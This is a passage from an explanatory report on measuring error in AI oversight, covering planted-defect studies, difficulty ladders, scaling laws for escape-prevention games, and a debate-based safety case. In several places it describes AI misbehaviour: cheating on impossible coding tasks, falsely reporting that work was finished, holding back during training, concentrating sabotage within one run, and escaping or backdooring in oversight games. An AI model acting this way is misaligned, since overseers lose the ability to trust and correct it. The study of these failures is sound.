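One task was to calculate a customer's running balance, and the planted defect was that the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The example supplied with the task would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

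Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Attempts out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test.) The largest loss was between the first two rows. In 23 attempts, participants checked the program only by rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own work. Of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, 34 were rated four or five out of five, so asking people how sure they were would not have identified the defective programs. Time was a better guide, and participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect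 and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

A planted-error test can also change the behaviour it measures. After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose better ones. One participant said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Reviewers in ordinary work have no such warning, so their catch rate is probably closer to 28%. The alertness may also fade. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

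A judge may reject a flawed proof because of a step that is actually correct, and a yes-or-no test will count that as a success. The *FindTheFlaws* collections therefore include specialists' notes on what is wrong with many of the flawed solutions, and sometimes where. Researchers can then score whether the judge identified the actual error separately from whether the verdict was right. Part of *FindTheFlaws* consists of arguments that correctly call a program faulty or sound but misidentify its errors, to test whether a judge notices.

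The main weakness of planted errors is that they may be easier or harder to find than real ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed the silent defect 75% of the time in the billing task and 8% of the time in another, a difference the researchers did not anticipate in their pilot. The researchers also used short tasks and scripted the agent's mistakes, and they acknowledge that these conditions are unlike real software development.

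Any estimate of how many defects reviewers have missed depends heavily on which errors are planted. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 39% of planted defects, the overall rate in this experiment, and also find ten real ones. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, about 15 more remain. The estimate would be about three more at the catch rate for the billing task, and 115 more at the rate for the hardest task.

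## Predicting error on harder questions from easier ones

Questions with known answers tend to be easier than the questions for which people most want amplified judgement, so error rates measured on them are probably too low for the harder questions. If error rises with difficulty in a regular way, experimenters can measure it at several levels of difficulty and use the trend to estimate the error on harder questions. A set of questions arranged for this purpose is called a difficulty ladder.

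The company could build a ladder from old supply contracts on which its lawyers agree.

1. Sort the contracts into levels of difficulty before any reader sees them.
2. Have the same readers, with the same help and the same procedure, judge the contracts at every level.
3. Mark the answers at the lower levels only, and fit a curve to the error rates.
4. Write down a forecast for the next level, with a margin of error.
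5. Reveal the lawyers' answers for that level and compare.

The order matters because somebody who has already seen the next error rate can nearly always find a curve that passes through it.

In an invented example, readers are wrong on 2% of contracts at level 1, 5% at level 2 and 12% at level 3. The log-odds of an error rate p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which gives −3.89, −2.94 and −1.99. These values lie almost on a straight line because each level adds about 0.95, which multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.6. Extending the line gives −1.04 for level 4 and −0.09 for level 5, or error rates of about 26% and 48%.

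A straight line in log-odds is a sensible default because it never predicts an error rate below 0% or above 100%. But other curves pass within 1.4 percentage points of the same three measurements.

| Curve fitted to 2%, 5% and 12% | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log-odds | 26% | 48% |
| Similar curve that levels off at 50%, the error rate of guessing between two answers | 23% | 35% |
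| Straight line in percentages | 16% | 21% |

The small samples also make the forecast uncertain. With 200 contracts at each level, it is based on 4, 10 and 24 errors. Even if the log-odds line is the right curve, chance variation in those counts gives a 95% range for the error rate of roughly 14% to 44% at level 4 and 21% to 76% at level 5.

The company also has to measure the amplified system itself, because an advantage at the easy levels may disappear at harder ones. Suppose the log-odds forecast is right for single readers, the readers err independently, and all contracts at a given level are equally hard. One reader then makes 17 times as many errors as a majority vote of three at level 1, three times as many at level 3, and about the same number at level 5.

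### When a new kind of mistake appears

A curve reflects only the kinds of mistake that were common enough to affect the measured levels. Suppose 30% of the level 4 contracts set the price in a separate document, which none of the easier contracts do. Readers unfamiliar with this arrangement overlook it 90% of the time, and on the other contracts they err 26% of the time, as the curve predicted. Their overall error rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 26%, or about 45%. Testing more contracts at levels 1 to 3 would have narrowed the forecast's margin of error without correcting the forecast.

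A kind of mistake can also occur at the easier levels but too rarely to notice. If it affects one contract in a thousand at level 3 and becomes ten times as common with each level, it will probably not appear among 200 contracts at level 3, but it will affect one in ten at level 5.

The company would discover either problem when it revealed the lawyers' answers, but nobody would at the first level without an answer key. At that level, trained debaters might also steer judges towards questions unlike any on the ladder.

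### What counts as difficult

The forecast depends on how the company measures difficulty. One measure is the time an expert needs. Suppose a lawyer needs one hour for a level 1 contract, two hours for level 2 and four for level 3, and the company wants a forecast for a 16-hour contract. If each doubling of the time adds one level, this is a level 5 contract and the forecast error rate is 48%. If the log-odds of error rise in proportion to the hours, the forecast is over 99%. Both assumptions fit the three measured error rates to within a percentage point.

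The share of judges who fail a question measures its difficulty more directly, but calculating it requires an answer key, so it doesn't work for questions that nobody has solved. The people whose failures define the difficulty levels should also be different from the people in the test. If the same answers are used for both, the error rate rises from level to level by construction.

This measure also stops working at the top of the scale. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, set difficulty tiers using one AI model's scores and then tested another model, GLM 5.3, on 240 tasks in four set-ups. The tiers kept their order except among the hardest document tasks, where GLM 5.3 did better on the top tier than on the one below in one set-up. The first model had scored zero on all 12 tasks in that top tier, so *EvoCowork* had needed a tie-break to separate them from the tier below.

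Difficulty could instead mean the length of the argument for the answer. This definition has some theoretical support, because longer chains of steps fail more often. But about half of people get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong, even though its solution is very short. The same answer can also have several arguments of different lengths, and for an unsolved question nobody knows how long the shortest sound argument is.

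The gap in ability between the AI system and its judge is easier to measure, because researchers can compare the two on other tasks. But this gap describes the participants and doesn't show how hard a particular question is, since the same AI can put both easy and hard questions to the same judge.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described a related series of task levels. People can reliably evaluate level 1 tasks alone, level 2 tasks with the help of an AI assistant trained only on level 1, and so on. He considered it an open problem to tell which level a task is on. An AI system might be better at this than its overseers, and misbehave only on tasks that are too hard for them to check.

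### One scale for judges and questions

Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each judge has an ability θ (theta) and each question a difficulty β (beta). The probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ−β)),

so the log-odds of being right are simply θ − β. A judge is right half the time on a question whose difficulty equals their ability, 88% of the time if the question is two units easier, and 12% of the time if it is two units harder. A computer finds the values of θ and β that best explain a table of who answered what correctly. Researchers can then compare judges who answered different questions, provided the sets overlap enough.

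If the levels of a ladder are equally spaced in β, the Rasch model predicts exactly the straight line in log-odds that the company used. It also implies that voting becomes harmful when judges of similar ability answer a yes-or-no question whose difficulty is above that ability, because most of them will tend to be wrong.

The model assumes that every judge finds the same questions hard, which is doubtful when some judges are people and others are AI systems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied it to six sets of test questions, using the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each set. Difficulty for the language models had little relation to the usual human measures. In one set of mathematical problems, difficulty correlated at 0.56 with answer length but at −0.08 with the number of reasoning steps. In a broad set of exam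 questions, those with longer answers tended to be slightly easier (−0.28). Questions ordered from easy to hard for human judges may therefore be in almost random order for AI judges, and a mixed panel would need a measure of difficulty that works for both.

### Overseeing a more capable opponent

Elo ratings, which chess players use, follow the same formula as the Rasch model but with an opponent in place of the question. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used them to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. In their games, a "guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini" that is trying to escape oversight. AI models play both parts. If their ratings in a game are E_G and E_H, the guard wins with probability

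1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one time in eleven.

Engels and colleagues used up to 14 models, and took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They fitted a curve of game rating against general ability for each role in each game. In its full form the curve is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again. Models below some level can't play the game at all, and above some higher level extra ability no longer helps. All three stretches appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. Flat stretches are a risk for any ladder, because measurements taken on a flat stretch can't be used to predict where the slope begins.

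| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As villagers, find the one secret killer among them through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault that the opponent has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, in a story told by a third model | 9.4% |

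The debate figure looks the best but is close to useless, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, while a guard that acts at random almost never wins the other games.

The curves had different shapes. In debate and the wargame, more capable guards did better, but more capable opponents did not. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a hidden fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

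The success rates in the table assume that developers cross the 400-point gap in the best number of steps. At each step of this scheme, called nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer for the next step. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but all of them have to succeed. Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over an equally able opponent, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Crossing the gap in one step then succeeds 50% of the time, two steps succeed 58% of the time, and four steps succeed 52% of the time.

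These rates are extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so no guard faced an opponent 400 points above it. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue without flattening and that failures at different steps are independent. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another. The debate curves come from 20 questions in each of four datasets, and in one of them more capable judges did hardly any better. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the numbers are out of date, although researchers could repeat the method with current models.

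### Training on easy questions

Easy-to-hard generalisation is the related hope that a model trained on easy questions, which people can answer correctly, will also answer hard ones correctly. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions, and Sun and colleagues found that training only on easy tasks could beat training on all tasks.

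Later work has been less favourable. Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six question sets into ten levels by difficulty for models, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The gains shrank with distance from the training level, and far from it some models did worse than before training. On the broad exam questions, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but the benefit soon faded in the harder half. Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated the effect partly because they relied on human measures of difficulty, which can class questions that are easy for models as hard. Their models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

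*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a similar pattern for student models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own attempts. Students trained only on grade-school word problems, or only on very hard mathematics, generally did worse than those trained on a varied mixture. The mixture was a different collection of problems, so difficulty may not fully explain the result.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder material. The probe is a simple formula that computes a truth score from a model's internal activity. When used to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time in a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 67%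 of the time in a model with 8 billion.

The probe's failure on political statements was more worrying. When the researchers asked whether the statements were factually correct, the probe's outputs matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. It was also about as confident about political opinions, which have no factually right answer, as about arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues found no method that was reliable on all their tests, though they did not try retraining the whole model and some of their tests were artificial. They discovered the failures only because they had the right answers, and they point out that in real use such a failure could stay hidden until it caused serious harm.

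This makes it difficult to rely on easy-to-hard generalisation in the cases that need it most. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, the training may not help, and researchers can't tell whether it did unless they can already judge the experiments the system designs.

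### Checking answers without a key

#### A larger team with more time

The company could compare its usual readers' answers with those of a larger panel that has a month instead of a day, and treat the panel's answers as correct. Suppose the usual readers are wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, the panel is wrong on 10%, and both are wrong on 8%. They disagree on 14% of the questions, so the company would estimate its readers' error rate at 14% instead of 20%. The comparison can reveal mistakes caused by haste, lapses of attention or missing expertise, but not mistakes that extra people and time don't correct.

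Such mistakes can last for decades. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

It is also unclear how much extra time and discussion improve people's judgement of AI outputs. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists both as open questions. It notes that people who used their time well would decide quickly on very hard choices as well as very easy ones, presumably because extra thought on a very hard choice helps little.

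#### Splitting the question in different ways

The company could also have two teams break the same question down in different ways. One team could go through the contract clause by clause while the other works out what would happen to the price in various situations, such as a rise in the cost of steel or a late payment. If the teams reach different conclusions, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 18% of contracts, for example, their average error rate is at least 9%.

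Disagreement between two teams gives a minimum error rate but no useful maximum. On yes-or-no questions, the teams would disagree on 18% of contracts if each erred independently on 10%. They would also disagree on 18% if each was wrong on 29% of contracts, including 20% that both got wrong.

Two teams can therefore agree when both have missed the same thing. GPT-5-mini split conversations about gardening into questions about gardening, which missed the hidden agenda, and a second split of the same kind would have missed it too. Consistent answers can also track something other than truth. Some of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested use no right answers, and look for a pattern in which a claim and its opposite get opposite scores. On the political statements, most of these methods also followed political leaning, which fits that pattern about as well as truth does.

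An easier check is to make a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a clause, and see whether the verdict stays the same. AISI wants researchers to try such changes with human participants, because some forms of debate work only if small changes can't overturn the conclusion. This check would miss a misconception that doesn't depend on the wording.

#### Waiting for events

Forecasting tournaments use questions whose answers will only be known later, so the answers can't leak to the people or AI systems being tested. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 AI systems finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, so adding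 weaker forecasters made the AI team much worse.

Earlier rounds show how badly an extrapolation can fail. In four successive quarters up to mid-2025, the AI team was 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points behind. A straight line through those figures predicted a gap of more than 20 points in the next round, but the gap in spring 2026 was 1.25 points. The AI systems had changed between rounds, whereas a difficulty ladder must use the same system at every level.

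Tournaments of this kind can't test judgement about the distant future. Metaculus reports that the spring round had 297 scored questions about events that resolved between January and May 2026. A forecaster who predicts the next few months well may predict the next ten years poorly, and it would take ten years to find out. A forecast of what would happen under a policy can't be checked if nobody adopts the policy. If someone wrongly forecasts that an AI system is safe to release, an accident may reveal the error.

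Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research in a similar way. People with AI help would try to solve a research problem whose results were published after the AI's training data ends, and experimenters would compare their answer with the published result. This tests more kinds of judgement than forecasting does, but it only works for problems that somebody has solved, and it can't detect an error in the accepted result.

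#### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, the answer can come with a proof that a computer checks line by line. One long-standing question was how the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) grows with n. The obvious method takes about n³ steps, and by 2024 mathematicians had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that it is 9/4, with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. Someone who had used a poll of experts as the answer key a year earlier might well have marked the right answer wrong.

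Results without a machine-checked proof are less secure. In October, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Maier notes that the withdrawals came after somebody found a sign error, and that none of the three had a Lean version. This count includes only mistakes that people found in the first day, so three in 722 is not an error rate.

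A proof checker can't detect that somebody has proved the wrong statement. The Lean version of the 9/4 result covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the theorem in the paper also allows division. This difference matters little, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent in infinite number systems. A similar mismatch could matter a great deal in a subject that people understand less well. To prove that an AI system is safe, somebody would first have to define "safe" formally, and the checker couldn't detect a danger that the definition left out.

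## What would justify trusting the answers

Few answers to important questions have a machine-checked proof, so trust in an amplified judgement will usually start from its record on questions with known answers. Suppose the company tests its readers on n contracts and they make no mistakes. If their true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1−p)^n. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Any higher error rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the test supports an error rate of at most about 3/n at 95% confidence.

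| Contracts tested | A lawyer's time for the answer key, at one hour each | Error rate supported with no mistakes | With one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | under a week | 10% | 15% |
| 300 | two months | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 18 months | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 15 years | 0.01% | 0.016% |

The last row also requires an extremely accurate answer key. If the lawyer is wrong on one contract in a thousand, readers who make no mistakes will appear to make about 30.

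By this measure, most experiments on amplified judgement are far too small to support high reliability. Khan and colleagues tested debate on 47 questions, so even a perfect score could only have supported an error rate below about 6%. The million Towers of Hanoi moves made without an error support a much lower limit, about three errors per million moves, if the moves count as independent trials. But that limit applies only to moves in this puzzle.

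*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for testing whether AI agents are reliable enough for a particular business use. Repeated runs on the same case don't count as new trials, and cases that share a patient or a customer should be grouped. If the company asks 300 questions about ten contracts, it may have little more than ten independent trials. Ten trials without an error would only support a claim that the error rate is below about 26%. The company also has to settle every detail of its procedure before the final test, and needs fresh questions if it changes anything afterwards. Otherwise it may choose a version that passed by luck. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without an error, but if the company tests 20 such systems separately, the chance that at least one does so is 63%.

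Even a well-run test covers only the kinds of questions it sampled. If one contract in a thousand is badly misleading, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 contains none. A debater trying to win may then lead the judge to such a contract.

### How much error is tolerable

Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Checking invoices may qualify. If a mistake costs the company at most £100, a 1% error rate on 10,000 invoices costs at most £10,000, and the company can correct the system when it notices a pattern.

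The formal definition concerns an AI system that makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost (ρ no longer stands for a correlation or a sensitivity), and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take account of a mistake. The goal is for the system to fall short of a well-aligned one by no more than some constant times

ρk√T.

With 100 times as many decisions, the permitted shortfall is only ten times as large, so the average loss per decision shrinks. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before anybody can correct it. If the company processes 500 invoices before it can retrain the system, ρk is £50,000. The bound is useful only if that amount is small compared with the total at stake.

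Christiano can't prove that neural networks achieve this goal, because the standard proof relies on a mathematical property their training lacks, but he expects roughly the same result in practice. His argument also assumes that developers can score each decision correctly. Retraining on people's judgements won't remove a mistake they don't recognise.

Training by reward can often tolerate an overseer who occasionally fails. Christiano pointed out in his work on reliability amplification that an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts an action's average score only slightly. But this holds only if the overseer has the same 1% chance of failing on every action. If one action in a hundred fools the overseer every time, the overall failure rate is still 1%, but those actions can earn the highest score and training will make them more common.

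A low average error rate is little reassurance when one mistake could be disastrous, as it might be when a developer decides whether to release a dangerous system. Even at an error rate of 0.01%, a thousand such decisions carry a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster, and retraining afterwards can't undo it.

Decisions that are individually low-stakes can be harmful in total. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI system could still do enormous harm there if people didn't understand what each piece was doing.

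### Declining to answer

A system can also become more reliable by declining the questions it is most likely to get wrong. Chatrath and colleagues tested this on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Under the proposed policy, a hospital would accept the confident verdicts and send the others to a clinician. If it accepts a share c of verdicts, a of those are right, and reviewers are right on a share h of the rest, then

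overall accuracy = c·a + (1−c)·h.

The researchers chose a confidence threshold for each system using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. On the first half, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Yet to qualify for a target of 76% overall accuracy, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes than GPT-5.4's was. By the formula, about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

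Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence ratings took only five values, and no available threshold met the hospital's requirement without sending every case to a clinician. GLM-5.2 needed very little review and scored 76.2%, but it failed to qualify because the test showed with 95% confidence only that its accuracy was at least 72.5%.

The amount of human work rises steeply with the target. At 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a clinician. No policy could exceed 90%, because the researchers assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time. They didn't measure this, and it may be too optimistic, since the cases that reach a clinician tend to be the hard ones. They calculated that clinicians would have to be right 68% of the time for Sonnet 5's policy to qualify, but 89% of the time for GPT-5.6-Luna's, so GPT-5.6-Luna's approval depended almost entirely on the assumption.

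Testing a system that can decline to answer also takes more questions, because only the answers it accepts help measure its error rate on accepted answers. If it declines 30% of 300 questions and gets the rest right, the test supports an error rate of at most 1.4%, compared with 1% if it had answered all 300 correctly. Declining also doesn't prevent mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

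The company with the supply contract can pass a difficult clause to a lawyer. If nobody can answer a question reliably, declining means going without an answer. That may still be the best choice, for instance if it leads a developer to postpone a release, but the developer gives up whatever it hoped to gain from the answer.

### A safety case built on debate

Test results are only part of an argument for trust, which must also explain why those results should hold in actual use. A safety case lays out the reasons for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, with evidence for each. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It focuses mainly on the danger of sabotage, such as faking data or putting false claims in a research paper.

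The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, do work that would take people one or two weeks, and send back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. It trains the agent through debate both before and during its use. The argument that this is safe consists of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
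| Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play | A proof that such debaters can exist with realistic computing power, signs that more training brings little gain, and evidence that the agent isn't holding back | An agent might avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, and researchers don't yet have a robust way to rule this out |
| Debaters who play that well are rarely wrong | A proof that debate closely matches the answers of the full tree of arguments, and reasons to think those answers are mostly true | Systematic human error, and conclusions that small changes can overturn |
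| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training, with a debate about every answer and action | Retraining comes too late if a few mistakes can do great harm |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and a calculation that the agent can't take that many in one run | Statements that are true but misleading, and coordination between runs |

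For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every remaining error, as if a skilled saboteur had chosen it. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage requires five bad actions in the same run. If bad actions occur independently, about 0.4% of runs will contain five or more. But if the agent can concentrate its bad actions, it can take five in one run out of every five at the same average rate. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from planning across runs, but this may not be enough, because copies of one system could reach the same plan without communicating.

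The company also checks the finished paper by having a version of the model, trained for the purpose, debate it several times. The company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. Repeating the debate catches random failures well, but a false claim that reliably misleads the judge will pass every time.

#### What the argument assumes about people

Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out over training, so their second claim depends on systematic errors staying within some limit. In their design, a model that imitates human judges decides the debates. The company must therefore show both that people are accurate enough and that the model imitates them faithfully.

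To measure people's accuracy, the company could run trial debates and compare human verdicts with known answers in a subject such as mathematics. In subjects without known answers, it could look for familiar biases. Buhl and colleagues warn that accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have biases nobody has identified, and that it is unclear how low systematic error would need to be. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. Among other things, they suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong, though this would require knowing which claims those are.

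The full tree of arguments might also give wrong answers even if people judge every step correctly. In an argument about a contract, a debater could use "price" to mean the unit price in one part and the total bill in another, and readers who each see only one part wouldn't notice. Some true conclusions may be impossible to defend step by step, because experienced researchers reach them by a feel for the subject that they can't put into an argument.

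Buhl and colleagues call their argument "not strong with current techniques". It depends on four claims all being true. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. Buhl and colleagues suggest adding other arguments, such as tests of the system's behaviour or studies of its internal workings. This helps to the extent that the arguments don't all fail for the same reason.

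They also accept that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope a developer could use an earlier system, under careful conditions, for the research needed to make later ones safe.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work of this kind for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have tended to use one to justify a system after developing it. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to a report written just before release, because the sketch specifies how the company should train the agent and build the data centre. But it does not work through two of the three dangers it identifies, malicious code and the agent's escape.

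### Why convincing evidence may still mislead

Buhl, Pfau and Irving, three of the four people who wrote the sketch, also joined Bowkis in arguing that a safety assessment can be convincing but badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next is safe. Each round produces an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

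Mistakes can accumulate under this plan much as they do in a chain of judgements. If each round has an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving an agent, there is an 18% chance of at least one such mistake in ten rounds. The wrongly approved agent would then help assess its successor, making later rounds less reliable than earlier ones.

Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard for a good answer and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. A central example is inferring from a test how a system will behave outside it. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to draw conclusions from substitutes such as honesty tests.

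Errors in AI-written research may also be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers miss, and Bowkis and colleagues add several other reasons. AI agents can make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. Agents can produce more research than people have time to read carefully. They may also start to design the metrics that later research uses to judge safety, so one flawed metric would affect every study that uses it.

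Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from spring 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. These figures show that a problem exists, but not that reviewers would miss it, since many errors of this kind are fairly easy to catch. The worry is that reviewers may miss more of them as the work becomes harder to check.

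#### Evidence that fails together

Even if every study is sound within its stated uncertainty, several may fail together because they share a method, a theory, or an AI model that helped to write them. Checking pairs of studies for such connections can miss this. Suppose each of three results is wrong half the time. The first two err independently, and the third is wrong whenever the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of the results are then independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth we would expect if all three erred independently.

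The connections can also change. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time. An assessor could keep the connections manageable by relying on a few key studies, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would show how much the new studies had preserved.

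#### Whether science's record is reassuring

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has made enormous progress even though scientists have often judged badly. Physicists corrected many errors of individual judgement by repeatedly testing ideas, building on them and discarding the ones that failed. An amplified system might correct itself in the same way.

They reply that this depends on how easily researchers can test their ideas. It has worked less well in psychology, where results are harder to verify, and a field can also become less reliable over time. AI safety is worse off because the decisive test may be releasing a dangerous system.

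That is a strong reason not to rely on eventual correction, but AI safety researchers do have some chances to learn from failure. They can test methods on weaker systems, where the risk is low, and catch bad ones early. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because many models' intentions are visible in their written reasoning or their actions are obviously deceptive. It is harder to judge whether a method that passes will still work on a much more capable system, which is the same problem as predicting error at the top of a difficulty ladder. How often the plan would fail in practice also remains unknown, since Bowkis and colleagues describe ways it could go wrong but do not measure how common they are.

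### Choosing ε without an answer key

Irving's protocol for dealing with human error in debate needs a value for ε, the assumed maximum share of questions people get wrong. Wei Dai asked how anyone could check such a value by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers.

Irving gave two answers. One was to compare people's judgements with those of a better-resourced team, though this doesn't reveal the mistakes that both make. The other was for developers to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on a task such as AI safety research, then lower it slightly. A larger ε allows for more human error, but it also lets Bob defeat more true claims. Irving admitted that this method "isn't amazing" but expected developers to set many safety parameters this way.

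The second method finds the largest margin for error that still allows useful work, but not how large a margin people need. If research stalls at a 3% margin, developers might settle on 2%, and if people are wrong on 5% of the questions, the guarantee fails without warning. Questions with known answers would help a little. If people get 5% of those wrong and the real questions are harder, developers can at least see that 2% is too low.

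#### Philosophy as the hard case

Dai's deeper worry was that debates might lead judges to questions unlike any they had considered before, which they would answer in confusion or only after a great deal of slow philosophical thought. Dai argued that people easily adopt wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Academic philosophers, for instance, firmly hold positions that other philosophers firmly reject. Dai hoped that people left to themselves still make progress over time, but thought the process too fragile to withstand much outside pressure.

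Irving suggested turning parts of a subject into formal rules. People would check the rules on familiar questions, and software would then apply them to unfamiliar ones. Dai replied that there is no quick way to become confident in such rules. Formal theories of rational choice and of learning from evidence had looked right at first, but closer study revealed serious flaws.

Irving compared those theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works across a very wide range of cases. Dai answered that in philosophy nobody can say exactly where that range ends. An AI system that used Newton's laws to answer every question about physics could fail disastrously, especially if an adversary were looking for cases where the laws don't hold.

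Irving's strongest reply was that people can know where a theory has been tested without knowing what should replace it. Physicists saw signs of trouble with Newton's theory long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. It might therefore be easier for a debate to establish that a question lies outside the tested range than to settle it, and the system would then decline to answer. As a result, people may be unable to use a better theory that an AI system has. Irving thought this limit was probably acceptable, unless competition between AI systems made the missing answers essential. Dai was also concerned about competition, since developers may abandon a method that leaves too many questions unanswered.

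Another participant in the discussion separated questions whose answers take a lot of work to find from questions that have no correct answer, and put much of ethics and decision theory in the second group. On that view, people must settle the second kind by deliberating about what they want, which is a different problem from making debate accurate. An error rate would have no clear meaning for those questions, because there would be no right answer to compare with.

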